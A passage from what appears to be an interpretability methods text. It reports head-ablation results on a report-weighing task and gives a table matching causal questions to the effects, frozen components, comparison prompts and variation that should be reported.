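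They also tested heads on a task in ordinary language, in which the model read 16 reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed and judged which state had more support. Its accuracy was 77.2 percent. Ablating eight heads chosen on this kind of prompt lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points, and ablating eight chosen only on symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as answers lowered it by 8.2 points. Ablating eight random heads from matching layers lowered it by 0.8 points. The heads chosen on symbolic prompts clearly matter more than random ones, but these figures lack confidence intervals, and the heads may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports.

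### Matching the effect to the question

The details that should accompany a measured effect depend on the question it is meant to answer:

| Question | Effect to measure | What to freeze, and at what value | Prompt to compare against | Spread to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens if this part is removed? | Total effect | Nothing; state the replacement value | Prompts like those the altered model will face | Variation across prompts, an error bound for the average, and results for random parts of the same layers |
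| What does it write to the output? | Natural direct effect | All later heads and MLPs at their values on the same prompt; state whether the normalization can change | A matched prompt with a different right answer | Variation across prompts and across right answers |
| Which part does it inform? | Effect along one path | Other heads before the receiver at their clean values; state whether MLPs can respond | A matched prompt that changes only the information in question | Variation across prompts, and how often the connection reappears in resampled data |
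| What takes over if it fails? | Change in the other parts' effects after its removal | The removed part at its replacement value; then the suspected backups at their values from the intact run | The same prompts with and without the removal | Variation across prompts, and results after removing or freezing random sets of similar parts |
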